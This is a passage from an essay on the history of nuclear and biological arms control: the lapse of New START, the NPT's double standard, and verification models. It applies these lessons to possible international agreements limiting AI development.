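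Cheating did limited damage to these negotiations. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Many Americans wanted to leave the treaty in response, but their government stayed in it and negotiated the INF Treaty and START while the violation was unresolved. Moscow addressed the problem only in 1989. American leaders could safely wait because a single illegal radar would not have enabled the Soviet Union to win a nuclear war.

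### New START and the year without limits

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the last treaty in the series, in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. To help get it through the Senate, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Trading weapons spending for support of arms control was an old bargain. Perkovich quotes Senator Stuart Symington complaining in 1972 that officials were using the SALT talks to "sandbag" Congress into heavy extra spending on arms.

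New START allowed one extension, which ran from 2021 to 5 February 2026. Russia stopped inspections and other checks in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). As the treaty lapsed, Trump called it "a badly negotiated deal", the newspaper Dawn reported.

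American officials gave substantial reasons for wanting something else. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that New START had covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons but only a fraction of Russia's, because it left out thousands of short-range weapons (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said it had covered none of China's, and that China was on course to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States, he said, could now expand its forces if the president wished, and would "negotiate from a position of strength". He added that American missiles in the range the INF Treaty had banned were close to deployment.

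The defence think tank NIPP (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said the alternative had been for the United States to "bind itself unilaterally", since Russia had stopped implementing the treaty. This is only partly fair, because Putin had offered mutual limits, and Russian officials said afterwards that they would stay within them for as long as the United States did. But the offer did not restore inspections, so the United States would have had less assurance of Russian compliance than it had with inspections.

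Washington's rivals saw the episode as an American attempt to gain the freedom to build more nuclear weapons. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026) quoted Russia's envoy in Geneva blaming an American readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". Sputnik is Russian state media, and Moscow has a motive to blame Washington, but DiNanno's remarks about expansion gave the envoy something to cite. So did the US Air Force's readiness to put more warheads on its land-based missiles if ordered, which TWZ reported in *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Liang reported that China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told DiNanno that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" and that the two largest nuclear powers had to make cuts first.

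Six months after the expiry, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported no dialogue between the two governments. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

Meanwhile, Trump was pursuing a cap on American, Russian and Chinese warheads. In May he said that Xi had given him "a very positive response", according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). On 19 November he met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen, where they declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters'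 *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the result "useful but woefully insufficient" in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The same three countries, with Britain and France, had already said the same about nuclear war in 2022 and gone further on disarmament. The five have held a formal dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no tangible limits.

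In a possible opening from China, Xi's published statement did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates, the Arms Control Association noted in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they halted their build-up, which he called "a hard thing for me to do".

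Two days after the summit, the arms control scholar Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposed a limit that would require no cuts. Each country would pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. By his count, the United States had 659 and Russia 540 when they last exchanged figures, in 2022, while China had about 492, or 642 if every Chinese launcher is loaded. The pledge would not limit warheads, so China could still approach parity. The pledge would be a weak signal at first, because each country would give up only weapons it does not yet have. It would become a stronger signal if a government kept to it while under pressure to build more.

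| Agreement or proposal | Who was ahead | Did the United States keep building? | What it gave up | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, with a monopoly | Yes | Nothing until controls were working, then its bombs | Never adopted |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States | Yes, with more tests than before | Tests above ground and under water | Still in force |
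| SALT I, 1972 | Neither overall; United States in MIRVs | Yes, mainly by adding warheads | Additional missile launchers | Five years, then informally until 1986 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | United States, in defensive technology | Research and limited testing | A nationwide missile defence | 30 years |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union, in missiles of this range | Yes, until it signed | 846 missiles and the right to replace them | 31 years |
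| START I, 1991 | Rough parity | Missile defence research continued | Thousands of deployed warheads | 15 years from entry into force |
| New START, 2010 | Rough parity | Yes, by modernising its forces | Deployments above the limits | 15 years |

### Giving up biological weapons first

In all of these cases the United States kept competing while it negotiated, but with biological weapons it stopped first. Nixon renounced them in November 1969, ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, and supported what became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention bans developing or possessing these weapons but has no inspections.

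The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

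The American renunciation was real and public, but it apparently failed to convince the people it most needed to. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had just hidden their work better. Destroying a stockpile is a costly signal, but it persuades only observers who can see that no secret stockpile remains.

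The United States also gave up less than it appeared to. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that a poorer country might find them attractive, so a worldwide ban would favour the United States. Soviet officials could have concluded that this was the American motive. The case therefore shows that stopping first does not substitute for verification, even when the government that stops is sincere, but it does not show that restraint generally invites cheating.

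DiNanno draws a harsher lesson from a similar episode in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons and Gorbachev announced matching steps. DiNanno told the Geneva conference that the United States had kept its word and Russia had not. Independent estimates, however, indicate that Russia eliminated most of its Soviet-era stockpile of these weapons. It still kept far more of them than the United States did, and with no agreed checks, the two governments still dispute what happened.

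### Whether American strength produced the agreements

Supporters of negotiating from strength usually cite the INF Treaty. NATO deployed its missiles despite huge protests, and the Soviet Union then agreed to destroy far more missiles than the United States did. They can also point to the ABM talks, since Moscow agreed to discuss missile defences in 1968 within days of a Senate vote to fund an American system.

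In both cases, it helped to have a particular programme that the other side wanted to stop, and to state clearly what would stop it. This is narrower than superiority. NATO was behind in the missiles at issue, and in 1968 the Soviet Union was rapidly catching up in long-range ones. American chip controls might give Washington similar leverage in AI, but it has not told Beijing which safety agreement would end them, whereas NATO said from the start which Soviet concessions would make its missiles unnecessary.

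Threatening to build new weapons is also risky. Perkovich notes that if no deal follows, the build-up may be larger than anyone needed, and that if one does, legislators and manufacturers may protect the new weapons from being bargained away.

Parity explains more of the pattern. A weaker state rarely accepts a limit that would lock in its inferiority. The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and agreed to limit missile numbers only when it had nearly as many as the United States or more. China now takes a similar position, with some 600 warheads against several thousand each for the United States and Russia. The Soviet Union did sign the test ban while far behind, but that treaty did not freeze the size of either country's arsenal.

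The cost of the race mattered too, as Johnson's letter shows, and the Soviet economy was much weaker in the 1980s than in his time. Domestic politics also mattered. Laird and Packard wanted superiority in missile defence, but the Senate would not pay for it, so they settled for a treaty. That could reasonably have made the American offer more believable to a rival, which could read about the votes in the newspapers.

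The INF Treaty also depended heavily on Gorbachev. Soviet negotiators had left the talks when the American missiles arrived, and they agreed to eliminate such missiles on both sides only under a leader who wanted to cut military spending and end confrontation with the West. Egel and Vaynman add that Soviet leaders had long resisted inspections for fear of exposing military sites and weakening the Soviet system's authority at home, but that their assessment of these risks changed in the mid-1980s. Some of Reagan's admirers credit American pressure for the change in Soviet thinking. It may have contributed, but we cannot determine how much from seven agreements and proposals in which pressure, economic strain and new leaders often coincided.

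Arms control did not require good relations. Egel and Vaynman point out that the superpowers concluded SALT I during détente but negotiated the INF Treaty in a tense period. They argue that a state needs a trusting relationship less than it needs to believe that the other side also benefits.

The events of 2026 provide a recent but brief test of negotiating from strength. Ten months after the United States said it would take this approach, it had obtained a promise of dialogue but no negotiations on limits. Perkovich had earlier observed that recent American administrations tended to invite China to arms control on terms they knew it would refuse, but which were good enough to persuade Congress to fund new weapons. Chinese officials will probably remember this when the United States proposes rules for AI.

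### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

After the 1960s, neither superpower could destroy the other without being destroyed in return, so each could accept limits that left it behind in one category of missile. A country that falls behind in AI has no equivalent protection from its own AI systems, although a nuclear power would still have the deterrent that Fearon describes. If AI made missile defence or the hunt for submarines much more effective, the dispute over AI would start to resemble the one over ABMs.

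Missiles and bombers are also easy to count. Lewis's proposal needs no inspectors because satellites can see launchers, although he is unsure whether about 150 Chinese launchers are loaded. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing or how capable the resulting model is. Limiting only what is visible is risky. Under SALT I, the two sides froze launchers but multiplied the warheads on them. Developers under a ceiling on computing power could likewise keep improving their algorithms.

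Governments owned the missiles, so a president who signed a treaty could order the armed forces to carry it out. But private companies build most advanced AI, compete with one another, and earn money from the models that would need to be restricted. A president would need a law to make them comply, and would still have to overcome the kind of resistance that Kennedy met from his military chiefs and Obama from the Senate. One advantage of such a law is that foreign governments could watch it being enforced.

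AI differs most from nuclear weapons in that a small lead could become decisive. With thousands of warheads on each side, a few hundred more would not have changed the outcome of a war, so the United States could tolerate the Krasnoyarsk radar for years. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a few months of undetected cheating might put one country permanently ahead, and its rival could not be as patient. If progress comes in small steps instead, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it may, AI would be closer to the nuclear case.

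The nuclear precedent for a decisive lead is the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and failed to get agreement. The durable treaties came later, between countries that could each destroy the other. The ABM Treaty took two and a half years to negotiate and the INF Treaty took six, while by most estimates the American lead in AI models is less than a year.

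## Double standards, moral standing and the nuclear non-proliferation bargain

The treaties between the superpowers mostly placed similar limits on both sides. But the nuclear powers have also kept nuclear weapons while asking almost every other country to give them up, and a government that leads in AI could make a similar request. Governments that receive such requests often call them hypocritical. They may mean that the requesting government does not really want the rule, or that it has no right to ask for it.

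Insincerity and a lack of moral standing are separate charges. A country with no AI companies might call for a ceiling on computing power only to hold back richer countries. It would be insincere, but nobody could accuse it of doing what it condemns. An American president might come to fear powerful AI and sincerely want the same ceiling while American companies go on building larger models. The president would lack moral standing, and a Chinese official could fairly ask why China should stop first.

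### Why a hypocrite may lose the right to blame

Shea notes in *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced* that hypocrites are accused of several faults, including deceit, a lack of seriousness about morality, a mismatch between judgement and action, and disregard for other people's equal standing. According to the philosophers Isserow and Klein, a mismatch alone isn't enough to make someone a hypocrite, because people change their minds and sometimes give in to weakness.

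The philosopher G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) discusses an Israeli ambassador's statement that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Someone accused of a wrong can deny the act, defend it, or challenge the accuser's right to condemn it. Cohen focused on the challenge, in which the accused can reply that the accuser has done something similar or helped bring the act about. A government seeking a nuclear bomb could tell Washington, "You have thousands," or, "Your threats are the reason I want one," though neither reply shows that building the bomb is right.

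R. Jay Wallace argues that people who condemn others for conduct they excuse in themselves lose the standing to do so because they treat their own interest in avoiding condemnation as more important than everyone else's. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argue that the hypocrite's unfair tendency to blame others but not themselves for breaking the same rule amounts to denying that people are morally equal. Since they think the right to blame rests on that equality, they conclude that hypocrites forfeit it for that rule, though not for every other rule.

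Other philosophers think that hypocrites lose standing because they do not take the rule seriously. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the equality explanation against critics who deny that hypocrites lose standing by rejecting equality. If the fault is unequal blame, a government might recover its standing by honestly admitting its own failings, but if the fault is a lack of commitment, it would have to change its conduct.

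These accounts all concern individuals, and they fit states imperfectly. A new government may sincerely condemn what its predecessor did, but foreigners will attribute both positions to the same country. States do, however, claim to be equal as sovereigns, so they readily take offence at a rule that binds only some of them.

### A state that builds what it asks others to forgo

A state may have a good reason for treating itself differently from others. A nuclear power can argue that every additional nuclear state makes war or theft more likely, so a rule against newcomers is worth having even if the existing powers keep their weapons. The argument is impartial only if the state would accept it when the rule excluded that state instead. American officials say that a lead for American laboratories protects the world from dangerous Chinese models. If they would not accept the same argument for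 a Chinese lead, they are relying on a claim about who deserves power that Chinese officials have no reason to accept.

A government that blames another claims moral standing, but it doesn't need that standing to offer a trade or give a warning. For example, Washington can offer to share safety research in return for Chinese testing without claiming to be morally better than China.

A demand can be justified even when the speaker has no standing to make it. The case for keeping AI models from helping terrorists build biological weapons depends on how dangerous those weapons are, and it would be just as strong if the government making it secretly ran its own biological weapons programme. Governments with better standing could then take up the demand. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, can press for nuclear restraint without facing the charge of double standards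 that Washington does.

Arguments about standing can also go on indefinitely without settling whether anyone did wrong. A reply to Cohen, also called *Casting the first stone*, contends that Cohen himself had no standing to condemn Israel's condemnation of terrorism. Starting such an argument is attractive to a government that wants to avoid discussing a safety rule.

### What the nuclear powers promised

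The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) made a double standard part of international law. It entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear facilities. In return, they receive access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise about disarmament. According to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, Argentine critics called the arrangement "the disarmament of the disarmed".

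The promise is in Article VI, which commits every party to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article specifies neither a deadline nor a number of weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the obligation includes concluding such negotiations, but nobody can compel the five powers to do so. The members without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressure in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely instead of for another fixed term.

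The nuclear powers can therefore answer the charge of hypocrisy by pointing out that other governments accepted the unequal arrangement when they joined the treaty. Those governments can reply that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain, which is a stronger complaint than inequality alone. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they did not break it by building nuclear weapons.

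### Whether others copy the nuclear powers

*US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (Kroenig, 2016) found no evidence that the size of the American nuclear arsenal from 1945 to 2011 was related to whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. If double standards destroy norms, more countries should have sought these weapons when the nuclear powers held more of them. Kroenig also found no evidence that the arsenal's size was related to whether states gave sensitive nuclear help to countries without the bomb, or to how they voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council. These results held when he measured the arsenal in other ways. He concludes that security, economic and political considerations drive these decisions, and that American nuclear policy explains little about them.

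This is good evidence against the simple claim that cutting the American arsenal persuades other countries to stay non-nuclear. But the arsenal has only one size in any year, so the test compares at most 67 yearly values, and much else in world politics changed over that period. A modest effect would be hard to detect because few countries have ever sought the bomb. The number of warheads may also be the wrong thing to measure.

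Knopf (2012) raised that possibility in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* before Kroenig published his test. He set out the causal steps that each side relies on and asked which were plausible, but collected no new data. A link between disarmament and non-proliferation could be direct, as when one country's arsenal frightens another into building its own. Indian officials, for example, often cite China's weapons as a reason for India's. The link could also be indirect, because governments that don't want the bomb themselves might resent the nuclear powers' conduct and refuse to help strengthen inspections or punish a violator.

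Knopf also considered two opposing arguments. One is that countries respond to regional rivals and ignore American disarmament. The other is that American cuts could encourage proliferation, because allies that doubted American protection might want their own weapons. He found that none of these arguments holds everywhere, and concluded that visible commitment to disarmament would help on balance, though probably only modestly.

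Knopf thought the strongest reason to expect a link was resentment of unfairness. Governments that have not fulfilled their own part of the bargain ask countries without nuclear weapons to accept stricter inspections and limits on producing nuclear fuel. Research in psychology suggests that people may withhold cooperation in such cases even when doing so leaves them worse off. In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, his Belfer Center summary of the article, Knopf added that these countries care less about the number of warheads than about signs that the nuclear powers mean to keep them for ever. He thought that US Senate approval of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the Senate had rejected in 1999, would be an especially strong signal to the contrary.

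Kroenig's test therefore tells us more about direct links than about the resentment Knopf describes. Security Council votes reflect part of a government's willingness to cooperate, but most countries are not on the Council in any given year, and many decisions about inspections never reach it. Neither author shows that American hypocrisy has caused any particular country to build a bomb.

Statistical evidence is mixed on whether the treaty itself reduced proliferation. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 earlier studies, of which six associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why the effect is hard to measure. Countries choose whether to join, and those with no interest in nuclear weapons join most readily,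 so members might have stayed non-nuclear without the treaty.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then comparing similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the two groups may still have differed in ways the model missed. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

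If that estimate is roughly right, an openly unequal rule restrained many countries even while its main sponsors kept thousands of warheads. Members gained some confidence that their neighbours were not building bombs, and many also had American or Soviet protection. These benefits are a much more plausible explanation for the restraint than the sponsors' own example. *The End of Inhibition* (2023) emphasises that the United States persuaded and coerced allies as well as adversaries, and argues that the international, domestic and normative foundations of this policy are eroding.

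### The ban treaty and the 2026 review conference

Many dissatisfied governments responded by writing a stricter rule. In July 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use them, with no exception for the five recognised powers. The treaty took effect in January 2021 without any of the nine nuclear-armed states, and no NATO member has joined. Its supporters stayed in the NPT and started no weapons programmes in protest. They rejected the nuclear powers' exception but kept the norm, whereas a simple theory of imitation would predict that they would abandon it.

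Even so, their frustration has made the older treaty harder to maintain. Its members review it about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals and a successor to New START. They also dropped a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, although even the nuclear powers could follow that rule without giving up any warheads.

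Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, although they disagreed about much else. Governments without nuclear weapons won one argument, keeping a call to ratify the test ban that the United States had tried to remove. Afterwards Ireland, speaking for a group that also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained that the nuclear powers had been less flexible than the countries without nuclear weapons.

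The immediate cause of the failure was a dispute over Iran, not disarmament. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that negotiators had deleted a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities under international inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward. The American delegate blamed Iran and said the United States had been ready to accept the final draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament.

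Both sides in the Iranian dispute had a case. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, had found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran's complaints about other countries' arsenals did not rebut that finding. But apart from any hypocrisy, the attacks raised the concern that other governments have less to gain from accepting inspections if doing so does not protect their facilities from attack.

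Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned after the conference that non-proliferation and disarmament were "two sides of the same coin". She said it was wrong for the nuclear powers to assume that other states would keep their obligations regardless of what the nuclear powers did. So far, Kroenig's data and Knopf's analysis don't support a claim that strong. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that governments still voice strong support for the treaty but have done little to follow through.

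### What happens when the accused points back

Governments accused of wrongdoing often reply that the accuser has done the same, a tactic known as whataboutism. The political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin measured how it affects American opinion. In August and September 2021 they surveyed 2,452 American adults, recruited online to resemble the national population.

Each participant read two invented stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election, and in the other it mistreated refugees. The foreign government was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. In each story the United States criticised that government and threatened to punish it. The accused government then declined to comment, denied the charge, or pointed to American misconduct. That misconduct was either similar and recent, similar but decades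 old, or unrelated (the torture of terrorism suspects). Participants also read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the counter-accusation.

The table shows how far support fell, in percentage points, compared with the story in which the accused government declined to comment.

| American misconduct in the reply | Approval of the US response | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent and similar | 18 points lower | 10 points lower |
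| Old and similar | 13 points lower | 9 points lower |
| Unrelated | 7 points lower | No significant change |

To the researchers' surprise, whether the reply came from a friend or an adversary made little difference. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia made the accusation and by 22 when Germany did. An unpopular government can therefore use the tactic effectively, as long as its accusation is accurate.

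Chow and Levin also asked why approval fell, which helps separate the two charges of hypocrisy. Doubt that the American criticism reflected a genuine commitment accounted for nearly 32% of the fall. Doubt that the United States was the best country to police such behaviour, which is closer to a question of standing, accounted for about 12%, and a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent accounted for about 5%. In this experiment, double standards reduced approval more by making the United States seem insincere than by weakening its standing to criticise. The percentages depend on statistical assumptions about how these beliefs affect one another, and about half of the fall remains unexplained.

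A second experiment in January 2022, with 3,200 American adults, tested replies the United States might give to the accusation. None helped significantly in the story about elections. In the refugee story, citing America's wider record of helping refugees reduced the damage to approval by eight points, while admitting fault and describing reforms reduced it by 11. Dismissing the accusation as a distraction did not help in either story.

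The participants were Americans judging their own government, so the results cannot show how Chinese officials or Brazilian voters would react. The results measure support for criticising and punishing another country, and people may oppose both while still believing in the rule that the country broke. They suggest that hypocrisy can reduce domestic support for a government promoting a norm, which it needs if enforcing the norm is expensive.

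### What hypocrisy costs a dominant power

In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* (2009), the political scientist Martha Finnemore argues that even a state without equals depends on others to accept its leadership as legitimate. In her account, too much hypocrisy undermines that legitimacy, but a moderate amount lets a powerful country profess ideals that it cannot always follow.

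She and Henry Farrell applied the idea to the secrets that Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden leaked. In *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013), Farrell and Finnemore argue that the leaks did harm less by revealing new facts than by documenting what the United States was doing. Foreign governments could no longer easily overlook American conduct that they had found it convenient to ignore. Good Authority's *The U.S. is losing its hypocrisy advantage* includes their prediction of an "accelerating hypocrisy collapse", in which Washington would have less and less room between its ideals and its interests.

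A critic quoted in *More on US hypocrisy* replied that other countries had stayed loyal to the American-led order even when they opposed American actions, because leaving it would have hurt them more. The later history of cyber-espionage partly supports the critic. Snowden's documents showed that the United States was hacking Chinese computers while complaining about Chinese hacking. Even after this exposure, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2015 that neither government would steal trade secrets online to benefit its companies, though observers disagree about how well China kept the promise. It helped that the rule was narrow. The United States said it did not spy for commercial gain, so it could propose the rule without giving up the spying it admitted to.

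By 2018, Farrell and Finnemore thought President Trump was too crude to use hypocrisy in the traditional way (*Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*). Other governments can hold a government to an ideal it professes, but one that openly puts its own interests first is hard to catch in a contradiction. Diplomats could quote Article VI to the nuclear powers for half a century because those powers had signed it. They have no comparable promise from Washington about AI.

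### When the norm suffers as well as its sponsor

The NPT has survived its sponsors' double standard because most members have their own reasons to keep it. A country that does not want its neighbour to have the bomb would gain little by leaving the treaty to protest against American warheads. An AI norm could survive for the same reason if each country benefits from following it whatever the sponsor does. For example, a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA protects itself from attackers who would buy from its own suppliers, even if American screening is lax. Chinese officials could therefore call an American request for screening hypocritical and still adopt the rule.

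A double standard does more damage when a norm depends on voluntary help. In Knopf's account, resentful governments do not build bombs, but they can refuse extra inspections or decline to support sanctions. A system for reporting AI accidents would also depend on goodwill, since a government can easily hide an embarrassing failure. If Washington demanded reports from other governments while concealing accidents at American laboratories, those governments would probably report as little as they could.

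The damage is worst when the sponsor causes the harm that the norm is supposed to prevent. If the United States let AI systems decide on nuclear launches while asking China not to, Chinese restraint would not protect China from an American malfunction. A country that tested its own models carefully would still be exposed to an accident with an untested American one. The other side then loses much of the benefit of the rule and may stop following it even without resentment.

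A capability limit that exempted the leading country would be the closest AI equivalent of the NPT, but would probably be harder to defend. The five nuclear powers could point to a fixed cutoff date, offer peaceful technology and promise eventual disarmament, and many members also had a superpower's protection. The United States currently offers China none of these in AI. It would be asking China to accept permanent inferiority in a technology China also wants for its economy, without promising to negotiate an end to the exemption.

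## Checking compliance without giving away the lead

A government that distrusts its rival can still accept a limit on AI if it can check whether the rival is complying. Verification can work where signals of good faith have failed, because it relies on evidence of what the rival does rather than a judgement about its motives.

A state seeking superiority may still resist verification. Much of a lead in AI consists of secrets, such as training methods and the weights (the learned numbers that make up a finished model). An inspector who confirms that a laboratory is obeying a limit may also learn how it got ahead. The country that is behind also has secrets to protect, including where its data centres are and how far behind it is.

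### Too little openness and too much

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could save much of that money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, yet they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can show that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect it.

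In their model, one state could arm and the other watches it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Without a deal, the first state arms because new weapons would win it better terms. The watching state may respond by arming too, or by attacking.
2. A deal saves both of them these costs. The watching state can use part of the saving to reward compliance, and withdraw the reward if it detects cheating.
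3. The reward works only if detection is likely enough. Satellites and spies sometimes provide enough information, and then the states can do without inspectors.
4. If they don't, the first state has to open itself to inspection. Inspectors may then learn things that would help its rival in a war or an arms race.
5. Beyond some level of openness, the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal.

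An agreement therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating without endangering the inspected state. Suppose deterring a cheat takes a 60% chance of detection. If inspections become dangerous only when they are thorough enough to give an 80% chance, the two states can settle on any level in between. If the danger starts at 50%, no inspection system will meet both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would see a breakout at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. They add that even a government that believes in superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost. By this reasoning, a wish for dominance does not rule out arms control. But the model assumes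 that both states know what each would gain from racing, and overconfident governments might reject even a perfectly verifiable limit.

### Palaces, empty stores and missile factories

Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003, and had suspended its programmes by 1996. But it had obstructed inspectors for years, mostly at presidential palaces and Special Security Office sites. That office both hid Iraq's weapons work and guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

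Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have told whether they had. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how few military supplies it had, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. An AI leader whose advantage was smaller than it claimed would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

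During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but satellites later made SALT I possible without inspectors. The INF Treaty covered mobile missiles, which were harder to see. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The solution included a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type but did not reveal the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

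The evidence about motives is good, particularly for Iraq, but it is harder to show that the fear of exposure was decisive. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so any deal would have needed permanent inspections. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, but other causes also contributed to that spending.

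### Where AI falls on two scales

Vaynman and Volpe later asked which technologies make this problem worst. For 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, they rated how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector examining a widely used technology is likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

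| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

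A technology can move into the worst category over time, as satellites did. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from armed ones. By the late 1970s armies and businesses relied on them, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but could not find an acceptable way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

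Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category, since military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and the technology is spreading into many areas. They suggest rules about conduct instead of capability, which for AI would mean norms on how it is used. The drawback is that other states can respond only after someone has broken the rule.

AI was not one of their 24 cases, so this is an extrapolation, and it fits some kinds of AI better than others. The software that steers a drone is very hard to inspect without exposing military secrets. But training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Inspectors could count and monitor those chips without reading all the code, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Most technical proposals for verifying AI agreements start from this idea.

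### How likely detection has to be

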